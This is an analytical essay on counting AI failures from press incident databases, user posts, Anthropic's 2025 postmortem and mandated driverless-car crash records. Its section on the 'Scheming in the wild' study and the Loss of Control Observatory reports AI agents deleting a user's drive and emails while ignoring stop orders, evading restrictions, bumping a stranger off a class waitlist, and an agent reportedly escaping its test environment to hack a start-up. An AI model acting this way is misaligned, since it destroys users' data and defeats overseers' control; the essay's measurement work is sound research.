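Severity labels need particular care. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a rating of national-security impact as a proxy for severity in 75 entries about self-driving cars. None had the top rating, "severe", although two described the fatal crashes of a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. The rating seems to measure an event's wider consequences rather than injuries, so a count of serious crashes based on the "severe" label would miss both.

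### What one entry can stand for

Many entries describe a single event, such as a crash or a wrongful arrest, but others cover a series of events that the press treated as one story. For example, Paeth and colleagues mention an entry on a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Other entries cover individual Tesla crashes, so the same crash could appear in more than one entry.

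The editorial rules permit this kind of overlap. Atherton and McGregor allow an entry for a whole campaign alongside entries for events within it, if both are useful to readers. The database has entries on long-running Russian disinformation operations, for example, and a separate one on a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. It also includes harms to society that have no identifiable victim. One entry concerns YouTube's recommendation system, which allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result.

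Repeated failures cause the opposite problem. A fault in a popular translation tool or chatbot can harm thousands of people in nearly the same way, and editors don't have time to investigate each case. McGregor, Paeth and Lam therefore proposed the *variant*, an incident with the same system, the same causes and similar harms as one already in the database. Editors must decide whether a submission describes a known event, a variant or a new incident. Filing it as a variant need not change the total number of incidents, however often the failure recurs.

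Composite narratives make totals even harder to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues' search on chatbots and self-harm matched twelve entries for 2025. Only six were about individual people, three were composite narratives, and three reported safety tests in which testers got a chatbot to give harmful answers.

The OECD's monitor has more of these problems. By mid-2026 it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, over six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for 2025 cases on the same question about chatbots and self-harm and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and composite narratives, three individual cases were left, half as many as in the AI Incident Database. The two searches differed slightly, because they first limited the OECD's entries to American incidents involving chatbots or generated content. Even so, the OECD's larger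 total didn't mean better coverage of this harm.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that these databases still provide a reasonable lower bound for most harms, because so many failures go unreported that some double counting hardly matters. Their argument is plausible for common harms, but it depends on a belief about unreported failures rather than on verified entries.

### Six filters between a failure and an entry

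Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a failure must pass to reach a database. Any of them could exclude the railway chatbot's wrong refund advice.

| Filter | What has to happen | How the wrong refund advice could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone is able to notice the harm | The passenger never asks for a refund |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | She assumes that she misread the conditions |
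| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | She takes no screenshot and the company deletes the log |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The company pays her back and she tells nobody |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local paper runs the story but no contributor reads it |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The article says chatbots mislead passengers but gives no specific case |

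The pass rates multiply, so moderate differences at each filter produce a large difference overall. Suppose 90% of one kind of failure passes each of six filters, compared with 50% of another kind. Then 53% of the first kind reaches the database, compared with less than 2% of the second. The first kind would be 34 times as likely to appear, even though it is only 1.8 times as likely to pass each filter.

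Failures are most likely to enter these databases when they are sudden, new and obviously due to AI, and when the victim speaks English and has the means to complain. Mengesha and colleagues give the examples of an American chatbot whose shocking answer spreads on social media until the company issues a statement, and a fatal driverless car crash that a regulator investigates. Discrimination that victims challenge in court has a moderate chance of being recorded, as do failures discovered by academics rather than journalists.

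Slow and scattered harms seldom get through the filters. Suppose a lender in a country where few people speak English uses a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to challenge it, no journalist hears of it, and the lender eventually replaces it. The model may have harmed far more people than the viral chatbot did, but the database has no entry for it. Mengesha and colleagues reached this ranking by reasoning about the filters. They did not measure how many failures of each kind get through.

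For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents involving children from the three databases: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two researchers independently labelled the incidents by type of harm and main cause, then settled their disagreements. On a sample of 150, their agreement before discussion was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for causes, where 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions.

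A third of the incidents involved sexualised images of children or sexual exploitation. Addiction and compulsive use accounted for 79, or about 6%. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that the sexual harms are more common. When pupils at a Spanish school made fake nude images of their classmates in 2023, there were pictures, identifiable victims and a prosecutor. A child's dependence on a chatbot grows in private over months, and may never lead to a single event that could be reported.

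When the press does report a slow harm, it may be because the harm ended in a sudden one. In one case, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI. The researchers classified the harm as loss of life and recorded the unhealthy attachment only as the cause. Children who became just as attached but were not visibly harmed would probably not be in the data.

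The study also suggests that such entries reveal little about how reliable AI models are. Jiao and colleagues attributed 196 incidents (15%) mainly to a technical failure of the model, 779 to how people and organisations had deployed or overseen the system, and 297 to misuse. Even the technical failures often became serious only because of a human mistake. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. The incident made the news because armed police then handcuffed the student, and nobody had been required to check the alarm first. If a guard had looked in the bag, the detector would have made the same error, but the database would have had no entry for it.

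The exact shares are uncertain. The OECD's monitor supplied 86% of the incidents, and although Jiao and colleagues excluded duplicates, they say that related events may still be listed separately. The databases rely mostly on English-language coverage, and every account comes from an adult third party such as a journalist or a litigant. The study has no independent count of harms to children, and it infers underreporting from the absence of kinds of harm one would expect to find.

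### A comparison with California's collision records

Companies that test driverless cars in California must report every collision to the state, which creates a record independent of press coverage. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database month by month to see whether press-based counts follow the official ones.

The press covers self-driving cars unusually thoroughly. The 75 entries on them contain 565 reports, or about 7.5 each, compared with an average of 4.4 across the whole database, which had 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025. Press-based counts might therefore be more likely to work for self-driving cars than for other subjects, if they work at all.

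Monthly incident counts in a database built from press reports did not closely track the number of collision reports the state received. In the months that Abraham and colleagues compared, the database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly together and 0 that they have no linear relationship. Slow reporting doesn't explain the mismatch. Allowing the database a delay of two months gave the highest correlation, which was still only 0.199, and no shift of up to six months in either direction gave a statistically significant result.

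Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. Months fell in the same phase in both records 15.3% of the time, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Finally, they used an algorithm to find dates when the average count shifted. It found five in the state's record and three in the database, with two in common.

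The records can diverge, as they did for the driverless-car company Cruise. In October 2023, one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, and the company suspended operations. Its collisions in the state's record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the database, the level of incidents rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the surge in media coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but the database showed no fall.

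### How much weight the comparison can bear

The two records don't cover the same events. The state's record covers only companies testing in California. The database's entries come from several places and include Teslas with a human driver in charge. One entry is about allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software, not a collision. Even if the press had covered every qualifying event, the two counts would have differed. The correlation of 0.123 therefore reflects both gaps in press coverage and differences in scope, and the comparison can't separate them.

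The small numbers also limit how high the correlation could have been. Suppose the state receives an average of 10 collision reports a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and the press covers one in twelve, chosen at random. Such coverage would be ideal for following a trend because the probability of coverage never changes. But with most monthly press counts at 0, 1 or 2, chance would account for much of the variation, and the expected correlation would be only about 0.4.

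We should compare the observed 0.123 with a figure like that, rather than with 1. If we treat the months as independent, the 95% confidence interval for 0.123 runs from about −0.1 to 0.34. The result is still lower than we would expect from steady random coverage, but the gap is not as wide as it looks from the raw figure.

The phases could also match in only 39 of the 85 months. In the other 46, the database had no incidents, which automatically put those months in the phase "no evidenced occurrence". Abraham and colleagues never assigned that phase to the state's record because it had at least one collision every month, although they also give the range of monthly collisions as 0 to 22, which contradicts this. Of the 39 months in which the database had incidents, 13 matched, compared with about eight expected by chance.

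The shared change points are weak evidence either way. The two lists contain six different dates, each exactly 10 or 15 months from the next, which suggests that the algorithm could place a change only in every fifth month. That would leave about 15 possible dates, and random lists of three and five of them would have one date in common on average, and two or more about a quarter of the time.

Abraham and colleagues say that the records overlap for 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but that period is only 74 months long. The position they give for Cruise's suspension in the series fits a start in January 2019. If the series does start then, 85 months would run until January 2026, 11 months after the incident data end. The comparison may therefore include 11 months in which the database appears to be empty only because the researchers had stopped collecting from it. The published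 percentages fit a total of 85 months, so including those months would affect the phase results and probably the correlation too.

The exact figures are therefore unreliable, but the main finding probably still holds. Nothing in the comparison suggests that anyone could have estimated California's monthly collisions from the database. Yearly totals might be easier to estimate, since chance matters less with larger counts, but Abraham and colleagues did not test them.

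Even a close match would not have been enough to give a failure rate. Abraham and colleagues did calculate one, dividing 39 database incidents by the 23.4 million miles that companies reported driving in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The result is 1.67 incidents per million miles. The incidents come from a wider area than the miles, which raises the rate, and many collisions never enter the database, which lowers it, but nobody knows by how much. Abraham and colleagues advise caution in comparing their result with the rate for human drivers, which is about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles.

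### What experts can still learn from the entries

Abraham and colleagues accept that the counts failed, but argue that people who know the industry can learn more by reading the entries. To show this, they excluded the Teslas because a human was supervising them, and focused on California. They assumed that a company would not knowingly make its cars more dangerous, and that the number of incidents would therefore depend mainly on how far the cars drove. They then looked for signs of new deployments.

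Three entries stood out. A collision between a Waymo car and a bus in February 2016 marked the arrival of driverless cars on California's roads. An injury crash in June 2022 showed that Cruise had begun to operate there on a larger scale, and the October 2023 crash in which a Cruise car dragged the pedestrian led the company to withdraw. Abraham and colleagues say they found two of the most important shifts in the official record this way. The nearest change points in that record are December 2021, six months before the injury crash, and August 2023, two months before the pedestrian was dragged.

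This reasonably demonstrates that the text of an entry contains information that a count discards. It is weaker as a test of expert judgement, because the experts were the researchers themselves, who had the state's data for the same period and already knew what had happened. A stronger test would ask people who had not seen the state's data to date the changes from the entries, and then compare their dates with that data.

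The method also can't show whether the cars became safer. It assumes that safety did not get worse, which is something a failure rate is supposed to establish. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reading identifies changes in deployment rather than risk. For the railway chatbot, this would be like learning from news stories when the company introduced and withdrew it, but not how often it gave the wrong answer.

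### Judging the databases by their own aim

McGregor founded the AI Incident Database mainly to prevent repeated failures, and one well-described case can be enough for that.

He gives the example of a social network that plans to add automatic translation. A risk officer searching the database finds that a system once translated a user's "good morning" post as "attack them", and that the user was arrested. The company can then label its translations as machine-made so that readers are more careful with them. Similarly, an engineer working on image recognition can learn that a Chinese system identified a woman as a jaywalker because her portrait was on the side of a bus, and add pictures like that to the safety tests. Both can use the database this way without knowing how often such errors occur.

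*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists several uses of incident reports. Preventing repeats and discovering new risks require good examples, which a press-based database can supply. Checking whether a safety measure works and setting insurance premiums usually require rates, or at least counts for which the chance of an incident being reported is stable. The California comparison suggests that press-based databases are poorly suited to these last two uses, but it hardly affects the first two.

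Missing cases still matter for prevention. If the press never reported that a lender's credit-scoring model penalised certain postcodes, a bank that searches the database for such failures won't find the case and may conclude that there is little to worry about. The search results also give prominence to incidents that interested the press. McGregor treats the number of reports about an incident as a rough measure of public interest, and notes that incidents with many reports tend to be more damaging, more sensational or both. A product manager who used that number to decide which risks to address first would therefore be ranking them partly by how sensational they were.

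Preventing a repeat also requires knowing something about the cause. Paeth and colleagues say that editors often lack basic facts, such as how the system was configured or how many people it affected, and that sometimes nobody can recover them because the logs are gone. McGregor modelled the database partly on aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. But a crash investigation can show engineers which part or procedure to change, while a news story about a chatbot may report only that it gave a terrible answer.

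The number of failures the AI Incident Database has prevented is hard to estimate, because McGregor's product managers, risk officers and engineers were imagined users and prevented failures leave no record. Researchers can, however, check how quickly a warning becomes available. In September 2026, editors added an entry about a Kansas police lieutenant arrested in 2022 for using a network of licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. Within days they added another, about a California officer who had reportedly used the same company's system to track a woman he was seeing. The first case had been in the local news for almost four years, but it entered the database too late to help anyone prevent the second.

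## Bug reports and complaints posted by users

Press-based databases miss most failures that no journalist covers. Users can publish these themselves, often within minutes and whether or not anyone was harmed. The railway passenger could post a screenshot of the wrong refund advice, leave a one-star review of the railway's app, or report the fault on the chatbot developers' public bug tracker. These channels attract different users and differ in how they handle repeated reports.

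### Where users report failures

An *issue tracker* is a public list of faults and requests for one piece of software, usually on a code-sharing site such as GitHub. A vulnerability list records security flaws across many products. The best known is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each flaw a number. Outage pages such as Downdetector collect reports from people who can't get a service to work.

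| Record | Who usually reports | What prompts them | Repeated reports | What is known about use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue tracker | Programmers who use the software | A fault that holds up their work | Maintainers link them to the first report | Download counts at most |
| Vulnerability list | Security researchers and developers | Credit, payment or the need to warn customers | One number per flaw | Nothing |
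| App reviews | Consumers | Annoyance, or a request from the app | One review per account | Broad download bands |
| Outage page | Anyone who loses access | A sudden loss of service | Each report counts | Only the usual number of reports |
| Social media | People who expect an audience | Surprise, anger or a wish to warn others | Nobody merges them | Nothing |

Totals measure different things depending on how a site handles repeated reports of the same fault. If a fault stops 5,000 people from logging in, it might produce 2,000 reports on an outage page, a few hundred angry reviews and one open issue on a bug tracker. The outage page's total is roughly the number of people who complained, while the tracker's total is the number of faults.

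Outage pages also miss failures that occur at a steady rate. Downdetector declares a problem when reports rise well above their usual level for that time of day. A chatbot that gives wrong refund advice at the same rate every day would not trigger an alert, because complaints about it would already be part of the usual level.

### Why popular products collect more reports

Suppose two coding assistants both fail once in every 10,000 sessions. The first handles 10 million sessions a month and has a public tracker where maintainers answer quickly, so users report 2% of its failures there. The second handles 100,000 sessions a month and takes complaints by email, and its users publish only 0.5% of its failures. The first will have 1,000 failures a month and about 20 public reports. The second will have ten failures a month and, on average, one public report every 20 months.

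Rare faults appear more often in heavily used products. If one product has 10 million sessions a month and another has 100,000, a fault that occurs once in a million sessions would appear about ten times a month in the first and about once every ten months in the second. Someone choosing between them from their public reports would probably pick the second, although they are equally reliable.

Dividing the number of reports by the number of sessions doesn't always correct for this. Suppose a product has 40 faults, all common enough for users to find within a month. If use doubles, a tracker that merges duplicates will still list about 40, so the number of issues per session halves even though each session is as likely to fail as before. A merged count comes closer to measuring how many different faults the product has than how often it fails, which also depends on how often each fault occurs.

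### What software security learned from vulnerability counts

In *Buying into the Bias*, Christey and Martin (2013) criticised the long-standing use of vulnerability totals to argue that one browser or operating system is safer than another. Both had spent years running vulnerability databases. Researchers often examine a product because it is popular or because they have a tool that suits it. A new tool can produce a burst of reports about whichever product its author tries first, while a rival product with the same weakness gets none.

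A company that publishes the flaws its own staff find will have a higher total of recorded flaws than one that fixes them without disclosing them. Databases also differ in whether they count related flaws as one entry or several, so two databases can give different totals for the same product.

In a more recent example, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, began assigning their own CVE numbers in February 2024. Almost any fault in a kernel might affect security, so they decided to assign a number to nearly every fix for a fault that might do so. The yearly total of Linux kernel CVEs rose from hundreds to thousands, although the kernel had not suddenly become much less secure.

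An AI developer who opens a public tracker and pays for reports should likewise expect its count to rise.

### *Scheming in the wild*

The most systematic attempt to count users' posts about AI misbehaviour is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. It looked for signs of *scheming*, which the paper defines as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of its users or developers. Laboratory tests had already produced such behaviour, but critics objected that the tests were artificial.

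For five months from 12 October 2025, the researchers searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts that mentioned AI alongside an expression of shock or a term for deception or disobedience. Each post also had to contain an image or a link to a chatbot conversation, because they wanted transcripts of what the system had done. The search returned 3,391,950 posts.

A cheap language model, told to keep borderline cases, reduced these posts to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the remaining posts and their images and scored each from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. A score of 5 means that scheming-related behaviour is a more likely explanation than an ordinary error, although the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. In total, 895 posts scored 5 or higher. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 "scheming-related incidents".

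Besides scheming, this label covers agents that openly disobey their users. In one case, a user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on a drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that misunderstanding, rather than a hidden goal, may explain cases like this. The distinction matters less for a count of failures, because the user lost the files either way.

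The total depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored exactly 5. Raising the threshold to 6 would have left 182 incidents, and raising it to 7 would have left 30.

Two experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and Claude's agreement with their joint ratings was 0.77. This is reassuring about borderline judgements, but 52 posts are too few to estimate how many of the 895 were wrongly accepted. If Claude wrongly accepted one unsuitable post in 500, about 370 of the 895 would be errors, and a test of 52 posts would probably include none.

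The researchers counted 112 posts as one incident because they all described the same failure, in which an agent called OpenClaw deleted a user's emails and ignored repeated orders to stop. They probably overcounted when they treated five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents. By the researchers' own descriptions, two of the posts seem to concern the same deleted database and two others the same wiped codebase, while the fifth is a round-up of failures by several products. The database deletion dates from July 2025, three months before the study period began. A few such errors hardly affect the total, but they show that the study dates incidents by when people posted, which can be long after the failure.

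### A fivefold rise in five months

The study found 65 credible incidents in its first 32 days and 319 in its last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked whether people were simply talking more about AI misbehaviour. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so credible incidents grew much faster than complaints in general.

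This comparison makes it unlikely that growth in general discussion of AI explains the whole increase. But it doesn't correct for how much people use agents, which the number of posts about AI measures poorly. Several new coding models came out during the study, as did OpenClaw, which people can connect to their email and files. Someone who gives an agent that kind of access has more chances to see it disobey than someone who only asks a chatbot questions. The researchers list wider use and changes in reporting as possible causes.

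The researchers also expect the true number of incidents to be higher than their count, for several reasons. Many users who see odd behaviour never post about it. Programmers often can't share confidential transcripts from work, and people with less technical knowledge may not realise anything unusual has happened. X attracts technology professionals, so the study probably over-represents coding agents and under-represents AI in schools or hospitals. The method also discards some genuine cases, because a complaint without a transcript scores zero even if it is accurate.

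Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that only developers' internal data could show how many cases they missed. To estimate how prone a model is to scheming, they would also need to know how many times it could have schemed and didn't. Their count of 698 incidents isn't a strict lower bound, because they couldn't verify every screenshot. The better-documented cases still show that agents sometimes evade explicit restrictions in ordinary use.

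### What July 2026 can and cannot mean

The think tank now runs this kind of monitoring continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In late August 2026, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that the Observatory had recorded over 1,600 incidents that year, with almost twice as many in July as in June. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives exact figures of 158 for June, 306 for July and 1,664 for the year to 9 August.

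July alone had about twice as many incidents as the 148 entries Atherton counted for the AI Incident Database over three months. The OECD's monitor recorded the July cases as a single incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

The gap between 158 and 306 is too large to be due to chance if the reports are mostly independent. As long as the Observatory searched and scored posts the same way in both months, people published many more credible reports in July.

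But much of the contrast is due to June's low total. July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, almost the same as the 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study and slightly below a previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The new record of 11.3 a day, which IT之家 also reports, covers the 30 days to 7 August.

Several smaller increases can also combine to nearly double the count. If people used agents 25% more, agents failed 25% more often per use, and users reported a 25% larger share of failures, the count would rise by 95%. The July figures are consistent with this combination, but also with an unchanged failure rate.

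News coverage may have affected how users report failures. The Insider's *ИИ-модели все чаще выходят из-под контроля пользователей*, a Russian article on the Observatory's figures, mentions that in July an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked into a start-up's systems. After a story like that, users might watch their own agents more closely and be quicker to post what they find. The monthly totals can't show whether users did so.

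According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), software developers posted most of the incidents the Observatory recorded in 2026. A new tool popular with developers could therefore raise the count considerably, even if most people's experience of AI stayed the same. One exception involved an Australian gym member whose OpenClaw agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a class so that its user could have the place, and the person removed might never have found out why.

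The researchers also say that a growing proportion of incidents show more severe signs of deception. This may be better evidence of a change in behaviour than the total number of incidents, because more people using the same agents in the same way would raise the total but not the proportion. The proportion could still rise if users got used to minor disobedience and stopped posting about it, or if they began giving agents riskier tasks.

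### When complaints led to a measured share

In August and early September 2025, many users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers had become worse. Some suspected the company of deliberately lowering quality to save computing power. The complaints couldn't show how many answers were affected, since a popular product always attracts some complaints about quality.

Anthropic denied the suspicion in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and explained that three faults in its infrastructure had overlapped. The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the misrouting, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of the model's requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the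 people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

The share of users affected can be much higher than the share of requests affected because each user sends many requests. At a constant 0.8%, someone who sent 50 requests would have about a one in three chance of at least one going to the wrong server, if each request were independent. The requests weren't independent, because once one had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. As a result, some users had a much worse experience than others.

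The share also depended on where customers used the model. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Based on their own experience, customers on Google's service could reasonably have dismissed the complaints as exaggerated, while Claude Code users could reasonably have believed them.

These figures measure misrouting rather than wrong answers, and a misrouted request could still get a good reply. Anthropic gave no comparable shares for the other two faults. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes made a model discard the most probable next word.

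The complaints alerted Anthropic to a drop in quality that its own tests had not detected. The company said the tests missed it because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. But the complaints did not lead quickly to the causes. Each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made the reports seem contradictory. When complaints increased on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

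### How a report helps engineers reproduce a fault

A good bug report gives the product version, the settings, the exact input and the result, so that someone else can reproduce the fault. An engineer can then change one condition at a time until the fault disappears, which narrows down the cause. One careful report can be enough for this, no matter how many other users had the same problem.

Failures in language models are harder to reproduce because the same input can produce different answers. Anthropic found that, with the fault that discarded probable words, a prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. An engineer may therefore have to repeat a prompt many times. If it fails in 3 of 20 attempts, she has a rough failure rate for that prompt under those conditions, which a count of complaints does not provide.

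When an agent fails, the cause may also lie in a step that the user never sees. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a customer-service agent that looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice. If the order system rejects the lookup because it has received too many requests, the agent gives generic advice instead. A screenshot would show the poor advice but not the rejected lookup. Ezell and colleagues therefore want investigators to have the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Public reports usually lack this material, partly because it can contain sensitive data.

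When a company does have the logs, a reproducible fault can also help it estimate a failure rate. Suppose a passenger reports that the railway's chatbot gave the wrong refund advice about a ticket for a journey that crossed midnight. Engineers repeat her question with different tickets and find that the chatbot is wrong about 5% of the time for such journeys. They then find in the logs that 3,000 of the year's 100,000 refund questions concerned such journeys, so the fault would have caused about 150 of the year's 200 wrong answers, even though only one passenger reported it.

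## Crash and adverse-event reports required by law

The railway could trace the other wrong answers because it had logs of every conversation. Driverless-car companies have similar logs, and US law requires them to report many of their crashes. If a company also publishes how far its cars have driven, anyone can calculate a crash rate per mile. No other AI product has a public failure record this complete, but someone still has to decide which crashes to count and what to compare the rate with.

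### Who has to report a crash

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021. The order now applies to 106 named companies and covers two technologies. The first, an automated driving system, does all the driving under set conditions, as in a robotaxi. The second, a Level 2 driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed, but a human must watch the road. Companies must report a crash on a public road only if one of these systems was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it.

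NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the current thresholds, which took effect in June 2025.

| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Report within five days | No report |
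| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

Until June 2025, companies operating automated driving systems had to report almost any contact that caused damage, so report totals from before and after that date are not comparable.

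There are also more reports than crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 described only 977 separate incidents. Companies had filed updates as new records, and two companies often reported the same crash. General Motors, for example, duplicated the reports of Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned. The 2025 version of the order removes most of this double reporting.

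Companies must report a crash once they receive notice of it, even if the notice is an unproven allegation. Several people who commented on the order in 2026 wanted the reports independently verified, but NHTSA refused because this would delay them. NHTSA does compare the reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the 2025 version of the order for doing little about companies that under-report.

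Even when the law requires companies to report crashes, some go unreported, because a company can report only the crashes it knows about. Robotaxi operators usually learn of a crash from the car's own sensors. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that some manufacturers hear of a crash only if the owner tells them. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than a competitor simply because it knows about more of them.

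The order doesn't require companies to report mileage. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of safety defects and says it was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent rule, and Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* reports that the proposal may require companies to report their fleet size and mileage.

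### Why disengagements don't rank companies

California's collision reports go back to 2014, and monthly counts from the press did not track them. Companies must report any collision that causes injury or property damage, however slight, so many of the reports describe minor contact that a human driver would not report to the police.

Companies testing in California have also had to report their mileage and their disengagements, which are times when the automated system stops driving and the human test driver takes over. Dividing disengagements by miles gives a rate for each company, and journalists and investors might be tempted to rank companies by it.

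*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) explains why ranking companies by disengagements per mile would be unsound. Each company chooses its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy. Suppose one company tests in a crowded city centre and tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, while another tests on quiet suburban roads and tells its drivers to wait. The first could have ten times as many disengagements per mile and still have the better software. A company could also lower its rate by moving its tests to easier roads.

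The reports collected by California's Department of Motor Vehicles omit tests on private roads, in other states and in simulation. Different rules apply once a company moves from testing to a commercial service. The department describes the reports as records of each company's activity rather than a comparison between companies. The state has since broadened its reporting requirements, so even one company's figures may not be comparable over time.

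### Working out Waymo's crash rate

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, publishes its mileage voluntarily. Its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). Waymo puts the total at about 220.6 million by March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June. The fleet drove more than a third of the June total in the first half of 2026.

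Waymo's rate of crashes in which anyone reported an injury is 0.67 per million miles. The percentages it publishes imply 183 such crashes, whoever was at fault:

183 crashes / 271.3 million miles = 0.67 per million miles

If the crashes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a count of 183 is about 157 to 212, or 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1,024 over the same distance. Waymo's rate is 82% lower, with a range of 79% to 85% from sampling error in its own count.

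| Outcome | Waymo crashes implied | Waymo rate per million miles (95% range) | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The rate in the last row is based on only three crashes, but even the top of its range is about 85% below the benchmark. The rate could be slightly too low, because Waymo includes a crash in that row only after confirming its severity from a police report, which it can't always get in time. The company gives no separate rate for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough for a comparison with human drivers.

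*Comparison of Waymo Rider Only Crash Data to Human*, an earlier study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, covered 7.14 million miles to October 2023 and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles. That rate corresponds to only about three crashes, so it is uncertain, with a range of roughly 0.1 to 1.2. The current rate of 0.67 is 63% higher but falls within that range, so the difference is not evidence that the cars have become more dangerous. Waymo has also expanded into new areas since then.

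The definition of a crash affects the rate far more than sampling error does. In a study of insurance prices, Jang matched 648 Waymo crashes in the federal record with 116 million miles of driving. The resulting rate of 5.6 crashes per million miles is about 500 times the rate of serious crashes. Many of the 648 were probably trivial, since Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph.

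### How much the human benchmark matters

Waymo compares its crashes per mile with a human benchmark, which it calculates from police records after adjusting them in several ways.

NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes nationally are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, instead of 82%. The correction may be wrong for particular cities, but the airbag comparison doesn't depend on this estimate and also finds a reduction of 82%.

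Waymo excludes freeways when it compares its cars with human drivers because its cars have driven few miles on them. In the areas Teoh and colleagues studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways. The comparison is reasonable for city streets, but it can't show how the cars would perform on freeways.

Where the cars drive has a much larger effect. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Within each city, the company gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas with more crashes. Comparing city-centre taxis with drivers across a whole region would be unfair to Waymo, but readers can't easily judge how much this weighting changes the benchmark.

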